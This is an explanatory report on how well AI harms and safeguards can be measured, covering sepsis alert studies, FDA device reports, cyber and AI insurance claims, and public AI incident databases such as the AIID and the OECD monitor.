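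This validation measured the model's accuracy, not harm, so it can't show whether the model caused or prevented deaths. A large benefit is unlikely, though, because alerts can't speed up treatment for the two-thirds of patients the model misses.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The new version had an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This measure is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

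Those figures measure accuracy over a whole hospital stay, but staff respond to one alert at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.86 by stay but only 0.62 by individual prediction, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Too many false alerts can lead staff to ignore all alerts. According to the commentary, staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic alerts in 2023. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that staff evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts.

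By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The 2026 validation was not designed to measure its effect on deaths.

### Whether the alerts save lives

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency care, only three of which examined treatment or patient outcomes after deployment.

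Randomised trials mostly show faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes one in a Thai hospital. With the alert, 68.4% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it, but the median wait fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. In another trial, of 598 emergency patients, an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The median patient then spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days under standard care. Patients care about that outcome, and random assignment makes the result more convincing than the TREWS result, but it comes from a single hospital and includes the pharmacist's contribution. In the same review, only the two studies that weren't randomised found reductions in mortality.

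Hospital deaths may already be falling when a tool is introduced, and an interrupted time series can account for that earlier trend. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) applied this design to 718,000 patients of the English National Health Service between 2010 and 2020. The odds of dying within 30 days were 5% to 12% lower after hospital groups introduced sepsis screening tools. After the researchers adjusted for earlier trends, the fall remained significant in two of the three groups that had introduced a tool. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death, but this estimate is hard to interpret because deaths may already have been falling. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but it does not remove the error if the same downward trend was counted as a benefit in several studies.

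Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, found similarly mixed results across nursing. They searched for studies that could support a causal claim and found ten evaluations of machine-learning tools in use. Some reported lower mortality, but several of the controlled estimates showed no effect or were too imprecise to show whether there was one. Sepsis alerts probably speed up treatment, but it is still uncertain whether the AI in them prevents deaths.

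### Why an algorithm's mistake rarely becomes a device report

Hospitals and manufacturers also report harm directly. The FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions involving medical devices, and stores the reports in its MAUDE database. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched it for 823 AI devices and found 943 reports between 2010 and 2023, an average of just over one per device.

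Most of the reports concern a few products. A machine that identifies microbes accounts for 319 and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for over 98%, but their breakdown doesn't support this. The four largest of the 20 product categories contain 776 reports, or 82%, so no four devices can account for more than that. Most AI devices have almost no reports, which could mean that they are safe, that few people use them or that nobody notices their errors.

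The reports also lack basic information more often than those for medical devices in general.

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The paper's text gives 73% for the second row, but its counts (610 of 943) give 65%.

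The descriptions don't always show whether a device caused harm. The only two reports classed as deaths concern users of the glucose monitor, and neither description blames the device. One man reported a false reading after using an expired test strip. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The report is classed as a device injury, but the company traced the mistake to a human analyst.

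Many of an algorithm's errors can't be detected from a single patient. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and she turns out to be healthy, it may still have worked perfectly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it clearly overestimates the risk, but no single case shows this, and a reporting system built around single cases has nowhere to record it. MASAI's 82 interval cancers present the same problem. Nobody could tell from one woman's diagnosis whether AI support had caused a miss that two radiologists would have avoided. Only the 93 interval cancers in the other group show how many to expect without AI support.

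Doctors may also ignore a tool that gives poor advice, which isn't a reportable malfunction. Like drug side-effect reports, the database doesn't record how often products are used. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that device naming systems have no codes for AI, so researchers have to search for products by hand. Europe will make reporting compulsory for manufacturers once a new part of its database opens, but more reports of the same kind wouldn't help detect errors that show up only in groups of patients.

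### What makes medical outcomes measurable

MASAI avoided these problems because the researchers knew who was in the trial before any outcomes occurred. The screening programme had a list of the women, and the trial recorded which kind of reading each one received. Doctors later diagnosed cancers during ordinary care, so a missed cancer counted even if nobody suspected the software.

Sepsis alerts are harder to evaluate because they can change which patients are diagnosed. The 2026 Epic validation counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. Suppose that without alerts, 100 patients would be recorded as having sepsis and 15 of them would die. With alerts, staff also test and treat 25 patients with milder cases, one of whom dies but would have died anyway. Recorded mortality falls from 15% to 12.8% (16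 / 125), although the same people die. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version replaced the old one, so this effect was probably small in their hospitals. It could be larger in a hospital introducing its first alert.

Counting deaths among all patients, with or without sepsis, removes the problem but requires far more data. Of the 1,631 patients who died in hospital in the four health systems, 755 had sepsis, so an alert that prevented a tenth of those 755 deaths would reduce all deaths by only 4.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, a trial would need about 14,000 deaths, which would take nearly 2 million encounters. It would need more if it randomised whole hospitals instead of patients. A trial of this size would be too large for any single hospital but feasible across 731 hospitals.

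In medicine, ethics committees can allow random assignment when nobody knows which option is better for patients, and the Thai trial shows that this is possible even in emergency care. Such trials become harder to run as a tool spreads. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both Epic models with alerts turned off, but the hospitals already depended on them for patient care. Many Swedish regions have also started using AI in breast screening, so a larger trial that could show whether it prevents interval cancers may soon have to recruit women elsewhere, where two radiologists still read mammograms without AI.

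## Insurance claims for cyber losses and for AI failures

Most business software has no patient register or screening trial to record its effects, but its failures may lead to insurance claims. Insurers have sold cyber policies, which cover losses from events such as hacking and ransomware, long enough to compare the claims of firms with and without particular security measures. They have hardly begun to make such comparisons for AI failures, and many are still deciding whether to cover those failures.

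### How insurers connect security to claims

Insurers ask firms to fill in a questionnaire about their security before selling them a policy. Some also scan the firm's public internet addresses for problems such as outdated software. Analysts can later match either record to the firm's claims. Questionnaires cover the whole network but depend on accurate answers. Scans are more objective but cover only internet-facing equipment, such as mail servers.

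*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a commercial report that the insurance broker Marsh McLennan published in 2023, matches questionnaires to American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. The claims include warnings to insurers about incidents that led to no insured loss. For each security measure, analysts divided the probability of a claim among firms without it by the probability among firms with it. This is the inverse of the rate ratio, so a figure of 5.58 means that firms with the measure were 82% less likely to have a claim (1 − 1/5.58).

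| Security measure | Marsh's ratio | Difference in claims for firms with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening: software that enforces secure settings on every machine | 5.58 | −82% |
| Fixing "high severity" software flaws within a week | 2.19 | −54% |
| Fixing "critical" software flaws within a week | 1.57 | −36% |
| Multi-factor authentication for all remote logins | 1.25 | −20% |
| Multi-factor authentication for administrators | 0.85 | +18% |
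| Multi-factor authentication for the most sensitive data | 0.84 | +19% |
| All three kinds of multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | −31% |

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Marsh McLennan concluded that MFA works only when a firm uses it everywhere. That may be true, but other rows suggest that the ratios also reflect differences between firms besides the security measures. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, yet fixing critical flaws quickly appears to help less. This is likely because only 24% of firms fixed high-severity flaws within a week, and those firms were probably well run in other ways too. For hardening, the comparison depends on the unusual 4% of firms that didn't have it.

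The analysts tested each measure without adjusting for a firm's other measures. They warned against multiplying the ratios together because firms with one measure tend to have others.

Marsh McLennan's August 2025 update found smaller effects than its 2023 report. TechIntelPro reports that a breach was 9% less likely with phishing-resistant MFA, and 10% less likely for each additional 25% of a firm's computers with endpoint detection, software that watches for signs of an attack. If the reductions from endpoint detection compound, covering every computer would make a breach 34% less likely (1 − 0.9⁴), whereas the 2023 report implied 55% for a similar measure. Hardening, which was far ahead of everything else in the 2023 report, was no longer among the top four.

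Insurers that scan their customers' networks also report large differences in claim rates. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), an academic review of 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, collects their results. Coalition, a cyber insurer, found that firms using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to have a claim. At-Bay, another insurer, reported claims from 0.19% of firms that ran Microsoft's Exchange email software, 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those using Google's, with an average of 0.12%. If that average is an annual rate, an insured car is about 50 times as likely to have a collision claim as a firm is to make such a claim, so a cyber insurer needs far more customers to measure the same percentage reduction.

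Academic studies use more careful statistics but usually have worse outcome data. Many count infected computers or hijacked accounts instead of financial losses, although a security team can often deal with these before anyone is harmed. A Microsoft study found that MFA reduced the risk of account compromise by 99%. Google found that a prompt on a user's device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. Both companies were evaluating their own products. Their figures and Marsh McLennan's much smaller ones could both be right, because a criminal who can't get into a protected account may find another way into the firm.

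### Why good security can appear to cause losses

Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed research on cyber losses and showed that simple correlations can make security measures appear to increase harm, because large firms and frequently attacked firms adopt more security and also suffer more incidents. The usual worry with cars is the opposite, that careful drivers may be more likely to buy a safeguard and so make it look more effective than it is.

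In this invented example, a security measure prevents a fifth of claims at firms of every size.

| | Firms with the measure | Claims | Firms without it | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 800 | 64 (8%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Small firms | 1,000 | 16 (1.6%) | 4,000 | 80 (2%) |
| All firms | 1,800 | 80 (4.4%) | 4,200 | 100 (2.4%) |

Within each size group, the claim rate is 20% lower with the measure, but in the last row, which combines the groups, it is nearly twice as high (0.0444 / 0.0238 = 1.87). The combined rate is higher because 44% of the firms with the measure are large, compared with 5% of the firms without it, and large firms have five times the claim rate. An analyst can estimate the overall effect by applying each size group's rates, with and without the measure, to all the firms in that group. Across all 6,000 firms, there would be 160 claims if every firm had the measure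 and 200 if none did, which gives the correct effectiveness of 20%.

In real data, company size strongly predicts both network abuse and insurance claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study of web hosting companies in which the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue was the best predictor of claims.

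Comparing firms of similar size doesn't account for how much criminals want to attack them. Banks, for example, have good security and many incidents. Suppose that 40% of the firms with a security measure, but 10% of the firms without it, are in industries that attackers target twice as often as others. If the measure did nothing, the firms with it would have 1.27 times as many claims per firm as those without it (1.4 / 1.1). A measure that prevented 20% of claims would therefore appear to have almost no effect (1.27 × 0.8 ≈ 1.02).

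Bias can run in the other direction when firms with a safeguard are better managed in other ways. In one commercial study, 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA can't restore encrypted files, so the difference probably reflects better overall preparation. That preparation could also explain part of any reduction in claims.

Unlike crashes, cyberattacks can also shift to other targets. Suppose two groups of firms would each have 50 claims without a security measure. The first group adopts the measure and has 40 claims, but criminals who give up on those firms cause 5 more claims in the second group, raising its total to 55. Comparing the two groups gives an effectiveness of 27%, but total claims have fallen by only 5%, from 100 to 95.

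In 2021, Woods and Böhme asked which security measures reduce harm and concluded that an answer was "unavailable based on current evidence". The 2024 reviewers were more optimistic because they included insurers' data and looked for results that recurred across studies. Fixing flaws quickly and reducing the number of ways into a network ranked near the top in several studies. There is also a clear technical reason why these measures should work, so they probably do reduce losses. But the recurring results can't show by how much, because well-run firms could bias every study in the same way. The reviewers acknowledge that few of the studies were designed to test causes.

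### Which insurers cover AI failures

AI insurance is at a much earlier stage than cyber insurance. Most cover for AI failures in late 2026 is "silent", meaning that it comes from ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

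Insurers can now use standard wording to exclude AI from policies that previously didn't mention it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes policy forms for much of the American market, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes descriptions of the exclusions from Verisk, ISO's parent company.

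| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use these forms or their own equivalents by April (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers' policies include it. AIG, for example, says it adopts ISO's forms automatically. A lawyer told Jergler in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up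 for renewal.

Some exclusions are much broader. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for certain other liability policies applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", as National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains. That wording could include predictive text, which lets policyholders argue that it is ambiguous. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes AI exclusions and has told insurers that if they impose them, it will advise clients to buy cover elsewhere.

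Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re insures against models that perform worse than promised, with limits of up to $50 million. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that CFC has added explicit AI cover to existing policies. Two newer companies with links to the Lloyd's of London market, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, specialise in AI risks. Cowbell will start selling a separate policy to small and medium-sized American businesses on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy will cover AI systems that exceed their authority, expose data or produce unsafe output.

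These limits are far below what the largest AI developers could owe. Testudo's chief executive said the multibillion-dollar cover they want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

### Setting a price without a loss history

A car insurer can base its prices on millions of past claims, and even a driverless fleet can be priced partly from its own record. To price cover for AI errors, underwriters often rely on simulated tests of how frequently a system goes wrong, according to Hindustan Times. The article calls this a de facto audit, because an outsider has to examine the technology before insuring it. Brokers and insurers also say they could require particular safeguards as a condition of cover.

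A simple version of the calculation, with invented numbers, starts with a system that handles 100,000 invoices a year and gets 0.2% of them wrong in tests. If 5% of the errors cause a loss, and the average loss is $2,000, the expected cost is:

100,000 × 0.002 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $20,000 a year

The insurer adds its expenses and a margin for uncertainty to the expected cost. Only the 0.2% error rate comes from testing, and it could be wrong if real invoices differ from the test ones. The 5% share of errors that cause a loss and the $2,000 figure are judgements until claims arrive. If the true share is 10%, the expected cost doubles.

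Munich Re's policy, which Mosaic Insurance also offers, partly avoids the need to estimate losses. It is "parametric-like", meaning that it pays when a measurement, such as a model's error rate, crosses an agreed threshold. This makes claims quick and objective but less useful as records of outcomes. A claim would show that the model made too many errors, which the insurer could have learned from a test, but not necessarily that anyone was harmed.

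### Looking for claims by safeguard

A targeted web search and searches of news since September 2026 found no published claim frequency or loss ratio (claims paid divided by premiums collected) for any AI safeguard. Insurers may have such figures in private files or client-only reports, but those that discuss AI claims publicly describe a limited record of losses. Allianz's *AI Risk*, from July 2026, says that few AI losses have been confirmed and that AI's part in many other losses is difficult or impossible to prove.

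By November, Allianz's commercial insurance arm was tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) reports that these claims included vehicle accidents blamed on faulty AI safety systems and shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements about AI. Allianz thought such cases could cost the whole industry about $100 million, but AI wasn't among the 20 largest causes of commercial losses.

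A list of AI incidents leaves out any that safeguards prevented. This limits what can be concluded from a claim reported in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply underwriters with data, says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If controls had prevented 100 incidents and another 100 had happened anyway, the controls could have failed to help in 92 of the recorded incidents and still have halved the total. Kenneally may be right that ordinary cyber controls do little against AI failures, but her percentage can't establish it.

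The most basic obstacle is the lack of policies. Kenneally says most companies haven't bought insurance specifically for AI. If 1% of AI policies led to a claim each year and a safeguard prevented a fifth of those claims, an insurer would need about 35,000 policy-years with the safeguard and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Insurers would also lose the comparison group if they all required the safeguard. Many cyber insurers already require basic measures such as multi-factor authentication (MFA).

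Claims involving AI are also scattered across different kinds of insurance. If an AI note-taker invents a detail and a doctor misdiagnoses the patient, the claim probably goes to the doctor's malpractice insurer. A theft that uses a faked voice is still a claim on crime insurance, as Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* points out. Other cases go to cyber, product liability or directors' insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions to work out what is covered.

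None of those categories identifies AI as the cause, so an analyst can't filter for AI-caused claims. Claims staff would have to record AI involvement consistently, even when nobody is sure of it. A safeguard that keeps detailed logs could distort that record, because the logs would make AI involvement easier to prove and firms with the safeguard would then have more confirmed AI claims.

An analyst could avoid this problem by counting every claim, whatever its cause, but the safeguard's effect would then be very hard to detect. If AI causes 2% of a firm's claims and a safeguard prevents a quarter of those, total claims fall by only 0.5%. Detecting that would take about 1.25 million claims. AI exclusions could also easily produce a larger fall without preventing any harm, because losses that a policy no longer covers don't appear in the claims record.

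Many disputes end in a confidential settlement, so outside researchers may never learn what the insurer paid or what went wrong. Even the insurer may not find out whether AI caused the loss, because a case can settle before anyone establishes the cause.

The model behind an insured product may also change several times during a policy, which usually lasts a year, so claims from January may be poor evidence about the version in use in December. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, predicts that conventional actuarial models will work poorly for technology that develops so quickly. It also warns that many businesses depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims at many of them at once. Those claims would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent claims. With 100 independent claims, the standard error of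 the claim rate is about 10% of the rate. If the 100 claims came from five independent faults that each caused 20, it would be about 45%.

### What a premium discount can show

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that lower premiums can encourage firms to adopt effective safeguards. This can reduce harm only if underwriters know which safeguards are effective. A discount reflects what an underwriter expects to happen, but it may also reflect competition for customers or a belief that firms that install the safeguard are careful in other ways.

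Underwriters' expectations can differ from the claims. Before Marsh McLennan's 2023 report, most insurers emphasised endpoint detection, MFA and tight control of administrator accounts, but hardening ranked far ahead of all three in the report's claims data. The 2025 update ranked endpoint detection above hardening, so the insurers may have been partly right. One year of unadjusted claims was a poor basis for rejecting their view.

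Loss ratios can show whether a discount was justified, but they are easy to misread. Here are three invented groups of policies.

| | Premium per policy | Claims per policy | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $10,000 | $6,000 | 60% |
| Safeguard with a 10% discount, losses 10% lower | $9,000 | $5,400 | 60% |
| Safeguard with a 10% discount, losses unchanged | $9,000 | $6,000 | 67% |

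Loss ratios can be identical, at 60% for example, even when the safeguard has reduced losses, if the underwriter expected the reduction and lowered the premium in proportion. An equal loss ratio is therefore evidence of lower losses only if the premium was lower too and the policies covered the same things.

Firms with a safeguard may file fewer claims for reasons other than the safeguard itself. If careful firms are the ones that buy a useless safeguard, an insurer can still profitably offer a discount for it, because the insurer only needs to predict claims. A regulator deciding whether to require the safeguard needs to know what would happen if careless firms had to install it too. For cars, researchers can get closer to an answer by using pooled claims and carmakers' equipment records. To do the same for AI, insurers would have to agree on how to record the model version, the safeguards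 in use and any AI involvement, and then pool those records across every line of insurance where the losses might appear.

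## What public AI incident databases can and cannot measure

Insurers rarely record whether AI contributed to a claim, but several public databases list only cases that involve AI. Most of these cases come from news reports. Two of the best known databases cover about 1,600 incidents, while another lists roughly 17,000 incidents and hazards. These totals can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous or whether a safeguard works.

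### How the databases choose and group incidents

Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) submit news articles, court filings and social media posts, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. AI need not be the only cause, but the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. Editors normally leave out theoretical attacks, failed benchmark tests and ordinary outages. If a lawsuit or another article concerns an event already in the database, they add it to the existing record.

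By the end of July 2026, the database's numbering had reached 1,618, up from about 750 incidents in 2024. That growth partly reflects when editors had time to look for incidents. Atherton (2026) explains that some of the 148 incidents added between May and July were found when editors worked through older reporting, including a batch from Kosovo.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, automates most of this work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one classifies the rest as incidents, in which harm occurred, or hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The models then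 classify the individual articles, and AIM lists the event under the most common label. Another model writes a summary and checks whether the event matches one already listed.

The third database, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, takes 1,600 incidents from the AIID, so it isn't an independent count. It uses a language model to classify them by risk, cause, type of harm and severity. Its developers have made spot checks but haven't completed a systematic validation.

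### Why the totals differ

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 14,530 entries in the OECD's monitor. The OECD total includes 5,312 hazards, and excluding them reduces it from about ten times the AIID's total to about six times.

Much of the remaining gap comes from how each database finds and groups its cases. The OECD's software searches far more news than the AIID's contributors can, but it counts some events more than once. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so a court hearing months later may become a new incident. It also includes general articles about a type of harm.

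Duplicates and general articles can greatly inflate the number of incidents a database appears to contain. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's AI incident monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

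In the AIID, by contrast, one entry can cover thousands of harms, so the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. A language model found 12 matching AIID entries for 2025 and estimated that they described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of those harms came from two entries about general patterns, one of them based on a statement from OpenAI about its users.

### What a count combines

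Even a database without duplicates would combine three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × probability of being reported

Suppose a chatbot company introduces a safeguard that halves the rate of harm. Over the same period, use triples and a widely publicised lawsuit doubles the share of harms that the press reports.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, in million user-months | 10 | 30 | × 3 |
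| Harms per million user-months | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Harms that occur | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Share reported | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

If a safeguard halves the rate of harm while use triples and the share of incidents that get recorded doubles, the number of recorded incidents triples. Dividing by exposure gives one recorded incident per million user-months both before and after, as if the safeguard did nothing. To see the effect, the analyst also has to know that reporting doubled. Ignoring a change in reporting can also make a useless safeguard look effective, if journalists lose interest in the harm soon after its launch.

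Comparing incidents with other news doesn't help much either. The OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That could be because AI is causing less harm, or because newspapers are printing more stories about AI companies' stock prices. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD analysis, divides the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each one's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while its harms increase if coverage of another theme grows faster.

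Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists, a method called capture-recapture. If one list has 60 cases, another has 80 and 40 appear on both, the second list includes two-thirds of the cases on the first. If the lists are independent, the second probably includes about two-thirds of all cases, so the total is about 120. But the AIID and the OECD's monitor rely on many of the same news outlets, so a case on one list is more likely to be on the other, and harms that never reach the press are missing from both. This makes the estimated total too low.

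### Checking the AIID against mandatory reports

Driverless cars are a rare case in which press-based records can be compared with a more complete source. California requires companies testing these cars to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's collision reports with driverless-car incidents in the AIID. The AIID had at most four incidents in any month, while the state had up to 22 collisions.

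One study assigned each month in each of two records to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The idea of phases came from disease surveillance. A month's phase depended on how high the count was compared with the record's average and whether it had been rising. The two records were in the same phase in 15.3% of months.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two people who each predict rain on a random 90% of days will agree on 82% of days without knowing anything about the weather (0.9² + 0.1²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

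κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Chance agreement between the two records was 9.7%, so:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

That amounts to 13 matching months out of 85, when chance would have produced about eight. (The dates in the paper cover only 74 months, a discrepancy it doesn't explain.)

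The AIID was a poor guide to when collisions rose or fell, even allowing for a test that was somewhat harsh on it. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting didn't produce a significant correlation. The test was harsh partly because the AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months, while the state record always had at least one collision, so those months could never match. In the other 39 months, the records agreed a third of the time, compared with about a fifth by chance (a kappa of roughly 0.15). The AIID cases also included Teslas with a human supervising and some incidents outside California, which the state record wouldn't contain.

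Dividing the AIID's incidents by California mileage gave a falling rate. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence either way.

The researchers had more success reading the reports than counting them. From the AIID alone, they identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. The reports therefore contain useful history, although people who already knew that history were likely to find it. The researchers also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous. This is reasonable for tracking deployment, but a safety evaluation has to test it.

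The names of the phases can also mislead. Under the rules, a month is "endemic and mitigated" if the count is near average and not rising, whether or not anyone has introduced a safeguard. Abraham and colleagues applied their method to 296 deepfake incidents and found a jump in March 2022, after which the level stayed high for 43 months. The rules labeled this period "mitigated", but the researchers changed the label to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that an outside intervention reduced the risk. That choice was cautious, but it means the "unmitigated" label isn't evidence that safeguards failed.

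The deepfake study also comes closest to using an incident database to evaluate a safeguard. It reports a significant fall in risk after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020. However, the AIID had almost no deepfake incidents before 2023, so the estimate depends on very few cases. The study measured exposure by counting the stars, a kind of bookmark, that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars show interest in a tool but not how much each person uses it, which can range from once to making thousands of videos.

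### Separating exposure from danger

Mengesha and colleagues use a different method that doesn't require a complete list of incidents. An analyst first writes a question specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods. Official counts are the best evidence, followed by combinations of partial sources and then expert judgement. If experts can't agree on a range, or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst gives no estimate.

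Dividing harm by exposure shows whether each use has become more dangerous. The result falls into one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence can't establish both directions, the question is "unclassifiable". A simulation then varies the estimates within ranges the analyst considers plausible and gives each category a probability. Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on five questions.

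| Question | Harm, earlier and later period | Exposure, earlier and later period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies that encourage or fail to discourage self-harm | 2.4 million, 4 million | 4 million, 12 million conversations | Mitigating (59%) |
| Driverless-car incidents with injury or damage | 537, 1,021 | 57 million, 187 million miles | Mitigating (91%) |
| Breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled attacks | Unclear | Unclear | Unclassifiable |
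| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors | Unclear | Rising | Unclassifiable |
| Losses to deepfake investment scams | Probably rising | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |

The 44% fall in harm per chatbot conversation, which looks like evidence that safeguards worked, is based on estimated harms that nobody counted. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, then multiplied by the share of poor replies in OpenAI's own tests, which they took to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. If their estimate of conversations were twice the true number in both years, harm and exposure would both double and the 44% wouldn't change. The fall therefore comes entirely from a surrogate measure that OpenAI published about its own product and the researchers applied to every company's chatbots.

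The 59% also depends on a judgement that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. If the factor is 1.5 for both, the same formula gives about 79%.

The driverless-car result is better because it uses crashes reported under the federal Standing General Order. The rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. Mengesha and colleagues list duplicate and incomplete reports as limitations, but not the June 2025 change that ended required reporting of some minor crashes. Assuming steady mileage through the year, the change would have had to eliminate about three-quarters of subsequent reports to explain the whole fall. That seems unlikely, but a smaller effect could still have exaggerated the improvement. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable reporting bias cancels out, but the June change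 altered the bias partway through the year.

The question about wrongful arrests was unclassifiable because the available counts include only cases that reached the courts or the press. The other two unclassifiable questions were about cyberattacks and investment scams. Such deliberate harm is especially hard to measure because criminals don't report how many attacks they attempt, and many victims don't report those that succeed. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. By one estimate, only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to the government or a consumer body. If that share had risen to 7.3%, complaints would have increased by half even if the number of victims had stayed the same.

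Mengesha and colleagues concede that their categories don't show how much harm there is. A harm can be classed as "mitigating" even if it affects more people every year. The method also misses a rise and fall within one period and doesn't identify new ways in which AI causes harm. Their suggestion that a mitigating result means existing safeguards are working goes too far, because harm per user can also fall when millions of less vulnerable people start using a product.

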